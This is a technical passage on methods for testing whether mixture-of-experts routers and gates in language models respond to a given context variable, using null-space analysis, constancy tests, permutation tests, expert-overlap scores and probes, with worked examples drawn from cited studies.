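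Some current routers change their output when all scores shift by the same amount. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes the router of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The router maps 7,168 dimensions to 896 experts. It applies a sigmoid to each score, adds a correction for each expert, selects the 16 highest totals and normalises the selected sigmoids into weights. Suppose two selected experts have scores of 2 and 0. Their sigmoids are 0.88 and 0.50, which gives weights of 0.64 and 0.36. Raising both scores by 3 gives sigmoids of 0.99 and 0.95 and nearly equal weights. If the second expert had a correction of 0.1 and the first had none, the shift would also move the second ahead of the first in the ranking. All E directions can therefore affect the output of a router of this kind.

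### How far C moves the scores

The contrast direction is the difference between the average hidden states for the two values of C:

δ = mean(h | C = 1) − mean(h | C = 0)

Because the router is linear, the average of Ph is P times the average of h. Hence

mean(r | C = 1) − mean(r | C = 0) = Pδ

Each entry of Pδ is the average amount by which C shifts one expert's score. If Pδ = 0, the theorem about equal averages in *LEACE* applies to the scores themselves. For a softmax router, the average differences between experts' scores stay the same if all entries of Pδ are equal. For a sigmoid gate, the equivalent of Pδ is the single number w·δ.

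The calculation needs a small adjustment for Engram's gate, which compares the hidden state with a key that depends on the memory. When the memory is fixed, the key is too, and the average shift in the original gate's score before the sigmoid is δ·RMSNorm(k)/√d, where δ is computed from normalised hidden states. A researcher could use this to compare contexts that the memory fits with contexts that it contradicts.

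The estimate of δ should come from inputs matched on everything else that affects the gate, such as how rare the token is. Sampling noise keeps Pδ from being exactly zero, so it helps to repeat the calculation with shuffled labels for C to see how large a shift noise alone produces.

Whether a shift matters depends on how close the experts' scores are. Suppose a router selects two experts, and the top three scores are 1.00, 0.60 and 0.20. The second expert leads the third by 0.40. If C lowers the second score to 0.55, the lead shrinks to 0.35 and the router still selects the same two experts. However, the first expert's weight, computed by a softmax over the two selected scores, rises from 0.599 to 0.611. The router therefore ignores C in its selection, but its weights change by more than a margin of 0.01. More generally, Labzin and colleagues prove that the selected set cannot change if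 every score moves by less than half the original lead, or 0.20 in this example.

An average shift of 0.05 could come from a shift of 0.5 on one token in ten and none on the rest. The 0.5 shift would change the gate's choice wherever the lead was 0.40. Even a uniform shift of 0.05 could change the choice for tokens with leads below 0.05. The researcher therefore needs the distribution of leads as well as Pδ.

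The share of δ that lies in the null space is easy to misread. In gpt-oss-20b, a random direction would have, on average, about 99% of its squared length outside the 31 directions that affect routing, so finding 99% of δ in the null space wouldn't be evidence that the router ignores C in particular. And the remaining 1% could still change the scores if P has large weights in those 31 directions.

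### What similar hidden states imply

Wang and colleagues give a bound on how much two tokens' scores can differ. Let Π project onto the few directions that account for most of the hidden states' size in the data. Their Proposition 1 is

‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖·‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

‖PΠ‖ is the most the router can stretch a vector in those directions, and the last term is small if the data has only small components outside them. In that case, tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores.

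They checked this at the middle layer of five models by taking pairs of tokens from web text and plotting the distance between their hidden states against the distance between their scores. The points form a triangle because tokens with close hidden states also have close scores, while tokens with distant hidden states may have close or distant scores.

The token pairs in the triangle with distant hidden states but similar scores are the most informative for a claim of blindness, because they show that routers do discard large differences. They don't show which differences, because two tokens from ordinary text differ in many ways at once. The bound can also be far above the actual differences in scores, as it was in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A large bound is therefore no evidence that the gate responds to C, though a small one does rule out a large response.

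Even a weak encoding of C can affect which experts the gate picks. Wang and colleagues removed the weakest directions from the hidden states on mathematical text, keeping 1,200 of 2,048. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. A test that records only the top-ranked expert could therefore miss C's effect on lower-ranked ones.

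### Load balancing and shared directions

The result that a penalty for uneven use of experts pushes a router to ignore shared directions is Wang and colleagues' Proposition 2. The proof supposes that each hidden state is hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ, where all tokens share μ and the individual parts ξᵢ are independent and average to zero. It uses a simplified penalty, the squared distance between the experts' average softmax weights and equal shares of 1/E. It also assumes that the scores are small, so that the softmax is nearly linear:

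softmax(r)ₑ ≈ 1/E + (rₑ − r̄)/E, where r̄ is the average score

Averaging over tokens cancels the ξᵢ and leaves only Pμ. With four experts and Pμ = (0.2, 0, 0, −0.2), the average weights are about 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%. The penalty is close to its minimum only when μ adds nearly the same amount to every score, and then μ has almost no effect on routing.

The penalty is only one term in the loss, alongside next-token prediction, so Wang and colleagues expect the router to shrink shared directions rather than remove them. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with such a penalty, hidden states grow more alike with depth, but after layer 11 expert choices do not, and the router gives the shared direction little weight. Trinity-Mini and Moonlight, which balance their experts without the penalty, show no such suppression. This fits the proposition, but the comparison cannot isolate the penalty's effect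 because both models also used a different optimiser, Muon. Trinity-Mini's hidden states also did not grow more alike with depth, so there was less to suppress.

The proposition makes some kinds of blindness more plausible than others. Whether an entry matches a question differs between tokens in the same text, so it belongs mostly to ξ, and balancing doesn't push the router to ignore it. A text's topic or language is the same for all its tokens, so it can end up in μ if training balances the experts over small batches with little variety. Wang and colleagues suggest this may explain an earlier finding that models balanced over small batches used the same experts for different topics.

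### Splitting the hidden state in two

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, used the router's weights to divide each hidden state into a part the router reads and a part it does not. The singular value decomposition P = UΣVᵀ gives a set of perpendicular directions, the columns of V, that span everything P reads. The two parts are

h_read = VVᵀh, h_unread = h − VVᵀh

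Since P·h_unread = 0, the unread part has no effect on the scores at that layer. A quantity that only raises all the scores by the same amount still counts as read, even if the softmax cancels it, because the split does not remove this common shift.

To find out what each part represents, they clustered tokens in gpt-oss-20b. At each layer from 8 to 16, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters based on the read part, the unread part or the whole hidden state. They then grouped tokens that shared the same clusters at all nine layers, sampled 100 groups for each version and discarded the roughly 5% that an automated rater found uninterpretable. Groups from the unread part were mostly repeats of one token, while groups from the read part contained different words with a similar function. Ten tokens from a group included an average of 1.1 distinct tokens for the unread part, 4.3 for the read part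 and 1.4 for the whole hidden state.

This suggests that routers in the middle layers mostly ignore which exact word they are processing. But the read part has at most 32 dimensions, while the unread part has over 2,800. Clusters in the read part may mix words simply because a smaller space holds less detail. Comparing the read part with a random 32-dimensional projection would have tested this, but Ye and colleagues did not do so.

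Their probes are more direct evidence. In six models, language, token identity and position were encoded mostly in the unread part, especially in middle layers. The difference between the read and unread parts narrowed in the first and last layers. The weights therefore show that the gate responds weakly to these features rather than not at all, and the size of that response has to be compared with the margin.

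The same experiments show why a correlation between C and the gate is poor evidence that the gate reads C. A probe on the unread part alone predicted the current layer's top expert with about 67% accuracy, although that part cannot affect the choice. The probe succeeded because the unread part and the part the gate reads are correlated across tokens. C could therefore correlate with the gate even if it sat entirely in the unread part.

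### Where the weights mislead

Models usually normalise the hidden state before a gate reads it, so directions the gate doesn't read can still affect it indirectly. RMSNorm divides the whole vector by its root-mean-square size, so increasing the size of one component shrinks all the others. In the earlier example, the gate has w = (2, 0) and b = 0. A hidden state of (1, 1) has a root mean square of 1, so normalisation leaves it unchanged and the gate is σ(2) = 0.88. If C changes the hidden state to (1, 3), the first coordinate becomes 0.45 after normalisation, and the gate falls to 0.71. In a softmax router without corrections, the same rescaling would preserve the ranking but make the weights more even.

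Language models use this effect at their output. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied final-layer neurons that write almost entirely along directions the output weights map to nearly zero. They fixed each neuron at its average value, once letting the final normalisation adjust and once holding its scale constant. For 100 random neurons, the two interventions changed the loss by similar amounts. For six of the studied neurons, holding the scale constant removed much of the change in loss. These neurons alter the model's confidence but rarely change its top prediction. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the mechanism is absent in versions of GPT-2 without normalisation.

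Something similar can happen between layers of a mixture-of-experts model. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that a larger output from the experts can, after normalisation, suppress information in the rest of the hidden state.

Recording h after the normalisation makes r = Ph exact again, but δ can still miss a change of scale. If an expert's score averages zero across tokens, halving every score doesn't change the average. Comparing the spread of the scores across values of C would reveal the change.

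A more general weakness is that δ reflects only averages, so it is zero in the earlier example where C depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that a softmax classifier can recover C in such a case, and the same construction works for a router. If four experts have the weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and the router picks the one with the highest score, each expert receives the tokens from one quadrant. C can then be read exactly from the choice of expert, even though every entry of Pδ is zero.

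Checking whether each individual difference lies in the null space gives a stronger guarantee than checking their average. If P(h − h′) = 0 for every matched pair that differs in C, the scores cannot respond to C on those inputs, however the model encodes it. But this check requires hidden states from matched pairs, and a researcher who has those can compare the gate's outputs directly just as easily.

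Any such result also applies to only one layer. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the part of the input that a router did not use predicted the next layer's top expert with 65 to 75% accuracy, compared with about 35% for the part it did use. Information that one router does not use may therefore help determine which expert the next router selects.

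## Constancy tests that change the context and hold the rest fixed

A more direct way to test a gate is to change C, keep everything else the same, and see whether the gate's output changes. This constancy test requires no assumptions about how the gate uses its input, so it works for every type of gate described above. The difficulty is keeping everything else the same.

Let Z stand for the factors to hold fixed, such as the token and its position. A gate is conditionally constant in C if, at each value of Z, its output g has the same distribution for every value of C. For a yes-or-no quantity,

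P(g | Z, C = 1) = P(g | Z, C = 0)

The definition of blindness compares inputs that differ only in C, but such pairs are rare in ordinary text. Two occurrences of "bank" at the same position usually follow different words, so the gate may vary between them even when C is the same. Conditional constancy allows this variation and requires only that the gate's values have the same distribution for every value of C. A gate whose values are more spread out when C = 1 fails the condition, even if its average stays the same.

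### How averages mislead

If we compare the gate's average output when C is true with its average when C is false, without holding Z fixed, the averages can differ even though the gate ignores C, or match even though it uses C. Suppose there are two kinds of token, t = 1 and t = −1, and a context variable c that is also 1 or −1, with each value equally likely.

The gate g = σ(2t) depends only on the token t, not on the context c. It is 0.881 when t = 1 and 0.119 when t = −1. If t and c agree 90% of the time, the gate's average is 0.9 × 0.881 + 0.1 × 0.119 = 0.805 when c = 1 and 0.195 when c = −1. This difference comes entirely from the token, although it makes the gate appear to respond strongly to c.

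Another example is the gate g = σ(2tc), where t and c are independent. Its output is 0.881 when t and c match and 0.119 when they differ, so changing c alone always changes the output by 0.76. But half the tokens match c whether c is 1 or −1, so the average output is 0.5 in both cases, which makes the gate appear to ignore c.

| Gate | t = 1, c = 1 | t = 1, c = −1 | t = −1, c = 1 | t = −1, c = −1 |
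|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(2t) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| σ(2tc) | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.881 |

Holding t fixed corrects both mistakes. Among tokens with t = 1, the first gate has the same value for both values of c, while the second moves from 0.119 to 0.881. But averaging the changes across both kinds of token can reintroduce the second mistake. Raising c from −1 to 1 increases the second gate by 0.76 for one kind and decreases it by 0.76 for the other, so the average change is zero. It is safer to combine the absolute changes.

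Holding t fixed also requires each kind of token to occur with both values of c. If t and c always agreed, no amount of data could distinguish σ(2t) from σ(2c).

### Matched pairs and shuffled labels

In a matched-pair design, the researcher writes two inputs with the same Z and different values of C, and records |g(x) − g(x′)|. Some difference is almost inevitable, because rewriting the context changes other things too. The design therefore also needs comparison pairs in which the context changes about as much but C stays the same. If the gate's value changes by 0.04 on average in both sets of pairs, the gate responds to something in the context, but there is no sign that it responds to C.

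Stratification uses naturally occurring text. The researcher groups observations that share the same Z, compares the gate across values of C within each group, and combines the differences. A permutation test then estimates how large a combined difference chance alone would produce, by shuffling the C labels within each group and recalculating the difference thousands of times. If the gate is conditionally constant, the real labels should give a result typical of the shuffled ones. Shuffling across groups would also break the link between C and the token, so a gate like σ(2t) would wrongly fail the test.

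When Z is continuous, like a word's frequency, few observations share exactly the same value. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) therefore divides Z into bins and shuffles within each bin. A 2026 paper with the same main title lets the bins depend on the observed values of Z. If the bins are too wide, C can still correlate with Z inside a bin, which brings back the first mistake.

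A small group provides little evidence on its own. If a word occurs four times, twice with each value of C, there are only six ways to assign the labels, so its p-value can't be below 1/6. Ten such words together allow 6¹⁰ assignments, about 60 million. The 2021 procedure assumes independent observations, but tokens from the same document are not independent. If C is a property of the document, such as its topic, the researcher should shuffle the labels of whole documents.

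### Splitting the gate's variance

The law of total variance divides a gate's variation into two parts:

Var(g) = E[Var(g | Z)] + Var(E[g | Z])

If Z is the token, the first term measures how much the gate varies between occurrences of the same token, and the second measures how much its average differs between tokens. Both example gates have a total variance of 0.145, which is entirely between tokens for σ(2t) and entirely within tokens for σ(2tc).

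The within-token term includes any difference that C makes between occurrences of the same token, so it limits how much C can affect the gate. If C is true for a fraction p of a token's occurrences and shifts the gate's average by Δ, it contributes p(1 − p)Δ² to the variance. Suppose the gate's standard deviation within tokens is 0.04. Then Δ can be at most 0.08 if C is true half the time, but it could be as large as 0.49 if C is true for one occurrence in 150, like the relevant entry in a phonebook of 150. A gate can therefore look nearly constant for each token in ordinary text and still respond strongly to a rare C.

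A large within-token term doesn't show that the gate uses C, because any other feature of the context could be responsible. Isolating C's contribution takes a second split:

E[Var(g | Z)] = E[Var(g | Z, C)] + E[Var(E[g | Z, C] | Z)]

The last term is the variance that C explains once Z is fixed. Small samples inflate it because averages of a few noisy values differ by chance. Shuffling the labels shows how large this inflation is.

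Researchers have applied similar splits to hidden states. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) groups hidden states by the next token, using tokens that occur at least 50 times. In every model but GPT-2 XL, 79 to 91% of the variance lay within groups. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) fixes both the current token and the task the model must infer from context. The remaining share of variance shrank with longer contexts and was smaller in later layers. A gate reads only some directions of the hidden state, so its split may look quite different.

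### The claim that routers ignore context

Much of the evidence on constancy comes from a dispute about expert routers. *OpenMoE* (2024), a report on an early family of open mixture-of-experts models, plots how often each of 32 experts received particular tokens. The token "ed" went mostly to a few experts, although it ends words as different as "preferred" and "led". The report concludes that the router chooses experts simply by the token's identity, which it calls context-independent specialisation. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral, which the report says probably began as an ordinary model without experts.

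These plots show that routing differs greatly between tokens, which is the second term in the variance split, but they don't show the size of the first term. If one expert received 70% of the occurrences of "ed", context could still determine where the other 30% went. The report also lists the ten most frequent tokens for each expert, and the newline is among them for most of the 32 experts. A router that used only the token's identity would send every newline to the same few experts, so something else, perhaps position or context, must also affect the choice.

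Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, point out that *OpenMoE* never checked whether a given token went to the same experts in different contexts. They also object that it shows only one layer. *OpenMoE* does say that other layers looked similar, but it gives no measurements.

### Tests with word meanings

In *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context*, Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas (2024) tested versions of the Switch Transformer, an encoder-decoder model, with 8 to 128 experts per layer. The router sends each token to one expert. For pairs of words that people had rated for similarity, they correlated the ratings with how similar the router's probabilities were for the two words, first with the words alone and then with the words in sentences.

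If the router used only the word, adding a sentence would leave the correlation unchanged. The average correlation rose from 0.277 to 0.379 in the encoder, with an increase for every number of experts tested, but only from 0.214 to 0.230 in the decoder. Arnold and colleagues conclude that routing in the decoder is much less sensitive to context.

However, the decoder's average is small partly because changes in opposite directions cancel. With 32 experts the correlation fell from 0.300 to 0.152, while with 128 it rose from 0.138 to 0.256. A fall also means that adding the sentence changed the routing, but in a way that matched human ratings less well. The average absolute change was 0.075 in the decoder and 0.101 in the encoder, a much smaller gap than between the signed averages of 0.016 and 0.101. Arnold and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so some of these changes may be noise.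 Adding a sentence also changes the word's position.

Only 8% of those pairs consist of the same word twice. For a closer match, they used Words in Context (WiC), a dataset that pairs two sentences containing the same word, with either the same meaning or different meanings. Routing was more similar when the meaning was the same. The effect, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), peaked in the encoder's middle layers and was considerably lower in the decoder.

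*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to six larger models from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families, using 1,000 WiC pairs. In one pair, "carry" means different things in a sentence about camping gear and one about sound travelling over water. Each prompt asked for a definition of the word, then started the answer with a fixed phrase followed by the word, so the tokens just before the word's last occurrence were the same in both prompts in a pair.

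Their second experiment changed one word and left the rest of the sentence alone, using SWORDS, a dataset of possible substitutes. In "My last show was glorious", they replaced "glorious" with "splendid", which preserves the meaning, or "notable", which doesn't. This tests whether routing reflects meaning as well as spelling. It isn't a constancy test for context, because the context stays fixed.

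In both experiments, all six models used more of the same experts when the meaning was the same. The result was significant at p < 0.001 for WiC (averaged over layers) and p < 0.0001 for SWORDS.

### Measuring overlap between experts

These p-values say little about the size of the effect, which requires a measure of overlap that is comparable across models. Suppose a router picks k of N experts for each of two inputs, and o experts appear in both selections. If the second selection were random, each of its k experts would have a probability of k/N of being in the first, so the expected overlap would be k × k/N = k²/N. The largest possible overlap is k. Olson and colleagues therefore use

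score = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

The score is 1 when the selections are identical and averages 0 when they are random. For DeepSeek-R1, which picks 8 of 256 experts, two random selections share an average of 64/256 = 0.25 experts. If two inputs share five experts, the score is 4.75/7.75 = 0.61.

The differences between same-meaning and different-meaning pairs appear only in a plot, whose scale runs to about 0.06. For DeepSeek-R1, a difference of 0.06 would be 0.06 × 7.75 = 0.47 of the eight chosen experts. For Llama-4-Scout, which picks one expert out of 16, about six more pairs in every hundred would agree on the expert. On average, then, a change in meaning leaves most choices of expert unchanged. The difference was largest in the middle layers, so averaging over all layers understates it there.

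Unrelated tokens would also score above zero in practice, because models use some experts far more than others. In Hayashi and colleagues' data, one of the 256 experts was among the eight selected for 67% of tokens at layer 14. Two unrelated tokens would both use it with a probability of about 0.67² = 0.45, so that expert alone would add more to the expected overlap than the 0.25 the formula allows for all 256. This baseline cancels when a researcher compares two groups of pairs from the same model, so it doesn't undermine Olson and colleagues' main result. It matters when someone treats a positive score on its own as evidence that two inputs have something in common.

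A more serious weakness is that WiC sentence pairs that use a word in the same sense are probably also more alike in topic and grammar than pairs that use it in different senses. Comparing same-sense and different-sense pairs separately for each word, with sentences of similar topic and structure, would help show how much of the difference comes from the sense.

### Why one example is not a test

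Wang and colleagues also compared the experts that gpt-oss-20b chose for the same text in different contexts. They tested "apple" in everyday and coding contexts, and a six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts. The chosen experts mostly overlapped in the first layer and overlapped less in later layers. They present this as evidence against *OpenMoE*'s claim and suspect that its models had too little training.

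The test covers only one word and one sentence, with no statistics. If position stayed fixed, though, even one change in routing refutes the strictest form of the claim. The explanation about training is doubtful. DeepSeek-MoE, where *OpenMoE* found the same pattern, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, compared with 1.1 trillion for the main OpenMoE model. The routing of "ed" and "an" also barely changed between OpenMoE's saved checkpoints. A simpler explanation is that *OpenMoE* measured how concentrated a token's routing was overall, while Wang and colleagues measured how it changed between two contexts, and both patterns can occur in the same model.

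*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) compares how a small language model routes the token "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". The model selects 4 of 1,024 experts at each routing step. Over three consecutive steps, the Jaccard overlap between the two selections (the number of shared experts divided by the number that appear in either selection) was 14.3%, 14.3% and 33.3%. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the routing is "genuinely semantic, not positional".

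Each selection has four experts, so those percentages mean the two selections shared one, one and two experts. The comparison lacks a pair in which "bank" keeps its meaning. If "muddy river bank" and "steep grassy bank" also shared only one expert, the change of meaning would not explain the low overlap. The words before "bank" also differ between the phrases, and the router may respond to them rather than to the meaning of "bank".

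Someone could use the same numbers to argue the opposite, that routing depends on the token. The overlap expected by chance is 16/1,024, or about 0.016 experts, so sharing one expert is 64 times what random selection would give. A single pair also doesn't show how much the overlap varies between pairs, and readers can't tell how many other words might have made a less striking example.

### What the selected experts leave out

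Overlap measures do not detect changes in the selected experts' scores, and therefore their weights, if the router still selects the same experts. Such changes can affect what the model writes. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, added a constant to the score of one chosen expert in each of 16 middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B to push the model towards writing clock times. A constant of 6 was enough to rank the chosen expert first in all 16 layers. Raising the constant to 8 left it first but increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.139 to 0.457.

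The opposite error occurs near a tie, where a negligible shift in the scores can swap two experts and reduce the overlap. Recording the scores as well as the selected experts guards against both errors. Arnold and colleagues took a similar approach by comparing the router's full probabilities, which is especially important for their model because it selects only one expert.

### Token and context, layer by layer

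Hayashi and colleagues tried to separate the effects of token and context at each layer. They had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 experts, write many programs for the same sorting task from a single prompt, and analysed 851 complete ones. They grouped programs that compiled to identical assembly code, so the programs in each group differed almost entirely in comments and blank lines. Then they aligned these programs token by token and calculated the Jaccard overlap between the selected experts. Random selection would give an overlap of about 0.016.

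| Layer | Same token, equivalent programs | Same token, different programs | Different tokens, equivalent programs | Different tokens, different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.828 | 0.709 | 0.087 | 0.101 |
| 14 | 0.618 | 0.485 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 20 | 0.597 | 0.437 | 0.212 | 0.194 |
| 38 | 0.616 | 0.401 | 0.207 | 0.118 |
| Average of all layers | 0.649 | 0.483 | 0.179 | 0.175 |

The first two columns compare identical tokens, and the overlap is lower at every layer when the programs differ. Context, or at least something other than the token, therefore affects routing throughout the network. In a separate comparison of 20 pairs of programs that began with the same text and then diverged, the overlap for identical tokens fell from 0.578 just after the split to 0.294 after 200 more tokens.

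Hayashi and colleagues' description of context as dominant in the middle layers is stronger than the table supports, since identical tokens share far more experts than different tokens do at every layer. They base it partly on a rise in the overlap between different tokens in the middle layers, which they attribute to shared context. Heavy use of a few experts, like the one that handled 67% of tokens at layer 14, would also raise this overlap. Comparing tokens from unrelated prompts would help decide between these explanations, but all the programs came from the same prompt.

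These results are compatible with Ye and colleagues' finding that routers in the middle layers use little information about the token's identity. Occurrences of the same token tend to have the same function in a sentence or program, so a router that responded only to function would still send most of them to the same experts.

Other attempts to explain routing also suggest that it depends on more than the token. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) described what each expert in gpt-oss-20b handles and scored how well a language model could predict the expert's activity from the descriptions. Descriptions based on features extracted from the hidden state scored 0.49, compared with 0.30 for those based on token statistics. *The Expert Strikes Back* concludes that experts are neither broad domain specialists nor simple token processors, and gives closing brackets in LaTeX as an example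 of what one might specialise in.

### From "context" to a named quantity

These studies make it very unlikely that routers in current models ignore context altogether. They give only weak evidence about whether a gate ignores a particular C, because replacing a sentence changes its topic, grammar, length and nearby words at once. A router might respond to any of these and still ignore whether a passage is relevant to a question.

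In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took C to be the domain of the text, such as medicine or code. They ranked the neurons inside experts by a measure that combines the router's weight with the neuron's activation and the size of its output. Across six models, the top 6.25% of neurons overlapped by 58 to 74% between samples from the same domain and by 15 to 24% between domains. Medical texts and code contain different words, so attributing this gap to C could be the mistake illustrated by σ(2t). However, most of the gap remained when they considered only tokens that occur in every domain. The measure also depends on activity inside the experts, so it does not test the router alone.

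*Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared routing in gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, using the marker that introduces the final answer. Fewer than 1% of each solution's nearest neighbours by routing came from a different effort setting. The separation is very clear, but effort may not be its direct cause. The study fixed the token that the model was about to produce, whereas the router reads the token before it. Higher effort also usually means longer reasoning, so the marker's position probably varied with the setting.

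Colons let us vary the context while keeping the token fixed. Ye and colleagues traced 500 colons through Qwen3-30B-A3B and found visibly different sequences of experts for colons in Python type annotations, before lists, and between hours and minutes. Athmaram and colleagues quantified the difference by finding the most common top-ranked expert for each use at each layer. The three uses had different experts at 26 of 32 layers.

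Here C is the colon's role, which the preceding token would usually reveal. A colon follows a digit in a clock time and a variable name in a type annotation, so a router that responded only to the preceding token would produce the same pattern. Comparing "12:" in a time with "12:" in a Python dictionary would rule out that explanation.

The phonebook task that Yarden and colleagues used allows an even closer match, because the question comes first. A researcher could keep the phonebook the same and change only whose number the prompt asks for, choosing names with equal numbers of tokens so that every entry stays in the same position. Alice's entry is then relevant in one version and irrelevant in the other. Relevance depends on whether two names match, just as σ(2tc) depends on whether t and c match. The researcher would therefore need to compare the gate entry by entry, because averaging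 it over all entries after each question would miss most of the effect.

Suppose the gate at Alice's entry is 0.30 when the question is about Alice and 0.24 when it is about Bob, while the gate at Bob's entry is 0.31 when the question is about Alice and 0.35 when it is about Bob. The gate is generally higher at Bob's entry, but relevance raises it at both, by 0.06 for Alice and 0.04 for Bob, or 0.05 on average. In comparison pairs, the researcher would ask about Carol and then Dan and record the gate at Alice's entry, which is irrelevant both times. If the gate moved by 0.05 there as well, the change could be due to the different name in the question alone. If it hardly moved in either comparison, the researcher would still need to show that the test had enough pairs to detect a response large enough to matter.

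Even then, an entry that matches the question also repeats a name from earlier in the prompt, and the gate might respond to the repetition rather than to the match. To separate the two, the prompt could mention both people, with Bob asking for Alice's number in one version and Alice asking for Bob's in the other. Both entries would then repeat an earlier name, and the versions would differ only in the order of the names and in which entry answers the question.

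## Decoding the quantity from the gate's output

A constancy test needs inputs that differ only in C, and these can be hard to write. Decoding works on ordinary inputs, if the researcher knows the value of C for each one. The researcher trains a probe to predict C from the gate's values alone, as Yarden and colleagues did with the 128 gates in each layer of their Mamba-2 models. If the probe predicts C well, the gate's values vary with C or with something that accompanies C. How much more a good score shows depends largely on the gate's width (the number of values it has).

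### Why width matters

A gate with several values can be written as g = σ(Wx + b), where x is the gate input and W has one row per value. The sigmoid is reversible, since ln(g/(1 − g)) = Wx + b, so knowing W and b is enough to recover Wx from g. If W has as many independent rows as x has entries, x itself can be recovered. For example, if the gate values σ(x₁ + x₂) and σ(x₁ − x₂) are 0.73 and 0.27, then x₁ + x₂ ≈ 1 and x₁ − x₂ ≈ −1, so x ≈ (0, 1). A gate this wide carries everything its input encodes, including C, simply because its output determines x.

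The scores below are approximate and are for the best linear probe on Wx, under the simple model used earlier for the phonebook probes. The inputs have 4,096 dimensions, the two groups' centres are six standard deviations apart, and W is random.

| Number of gate values | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 |
| 32 | 0.65 |
| 128 | 0.77 |
| 1,024 | 0.98 |
| 4,096 | above 0.999 |

In this model, an AUC of 0.95 from a single gate value would be strong evidence that the trained weights point along C, or along something correlated with it, but the same AUC from 1,024 gate values would be no evidence of this.

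A probe's accuracy also doesn't measure how much the gate's output changes with C. If the gate outputs 0.501 whenever C is true and 0.500 whenever it is false, a probe can decode C perfectly, even though the gate counts as ignoring C under a margin of 0.01.

A probe's failure to decode C is more informative when the gate is wide, because a wide gate has enough dimensions to carry C. If the same kind of probe decodes C from the gate's input but not from its output, the gate has probably discarded C or left only a weak signal of it. This conclusion holds only for that kind of probe. A linear probe, for example, misses a response to C that leaves the gate's averages unchanged. No probe given only the gate's value can decode c from the gate σ(2tc) in the previous section, because that value carries no information about c unless the token t is also known. Training a separate probe for each token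 would reveal the response.

### A random gate and a token baseline

To find out how much of a score comes from copying, the researcher can compare the trained gate with random gates of the same width, like the random projections suggested for the phonebook probes. The random W and b should be scaled so that the sigmoid's inputs have the same spread as in the trained gate. Only the trained gate's advantage over the random gates is evidence about its weights.

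*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a linear version of this control, projecting hidden states onto 64 random directions. The paper describes this as a comparison with a compressed copy rather than a chance baseline, since the projection keeps some of the original information. Shuffling the labels gives the chance level. The random gate's score has to be measured because theory does not guarantee it. *Is margin preserved after random projection?* (2012) describes data that a flat boundary separates perfectly before projection onto a random line, but almost never after.

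The trained gate could still be useful even if it only tied with the random gates. In *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024), routers frozen at their random starting weights worked almost as well as learned ones, probably because the rest of the model adapted to them.

A gate with a single value can copy little information, but it can still correlate with C through a proxy. In the earlier example where t and c agree 90% of the time, the token-only gate σ(2t) and a baseline that uses the token alone both predict c with an AUC of 0.90. A more useful test is whether adding the gate's value improves the prediction of a probe that already has the token as input.

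That comparison can mislead if the baseline is too simple. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, give an example that applies directly here. Suppose a token property O is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and C is true 73% of the time when O is −1 or 1 but 50% of the time when O is 0. A linear probe on O can do no better than a constant guess. Adding a gate equal to O² makes the prediction as good as possible, although the gate contains no information beyond O. Giving the baseline a separate weight for each token avoids this problem, because the baseline can then represent any function of the token.

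Liang and colleagues also measured how often such comparisons give false positives. They were testing whether the routing signals inside image classifiers help predict the classifiers' mistakes better than confidence alone. They replaced the real record of right and wrong answers with random draws whose probabilities depended only on the classifiers' confidence, so routing could add nothing. Routing still appeared to help in 308 of 600 evaluations when the probe was a small neural network, but never when it was linear.

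The false alarms came from the rule for choosing when to stop training. The software kept the version of each probe with the best validation accuracy, but the comparison scored predicted probabilities, and the baseline probe often stopped too early. Choosing by log loss removed the false alarms, but the comparison then missed a real signal of about 0.005 nats (the unit of log loss) in all 20 trials in each of two settings. A conditional permutation test detected the signal in 11 of 20 trials in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other. This test reassigns the routing values among inputs according to how probable they are given the classifier's outputs, and refits the probe each time. For a token baseline, the equivalent test shuffles gate values among occurrences of the same token. A probe may therefore fail because the comparison is too insensitive, even when the gate does use the context.

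### A forget gate and the size of forecast revisions

Foo and Chang (2026), in *Estimating the Conditional Forecast-Revision Scale in Sequential Models*, tried three ways of reading one quantity from the same gates and got conflicting answers. The quantity is the forecast-revision scale, which measures how far the forecast of the next value typically moves when the current value arrives. Suppose the history so far makes a high or a low value equally likely today. If a high value would raise tomorrow's forecast from 2 to 3 and a low one would cut it to 1, the scale is 1. If the forecast would move only to 2.1 or 1.9, the scale is 0.1. Formally,

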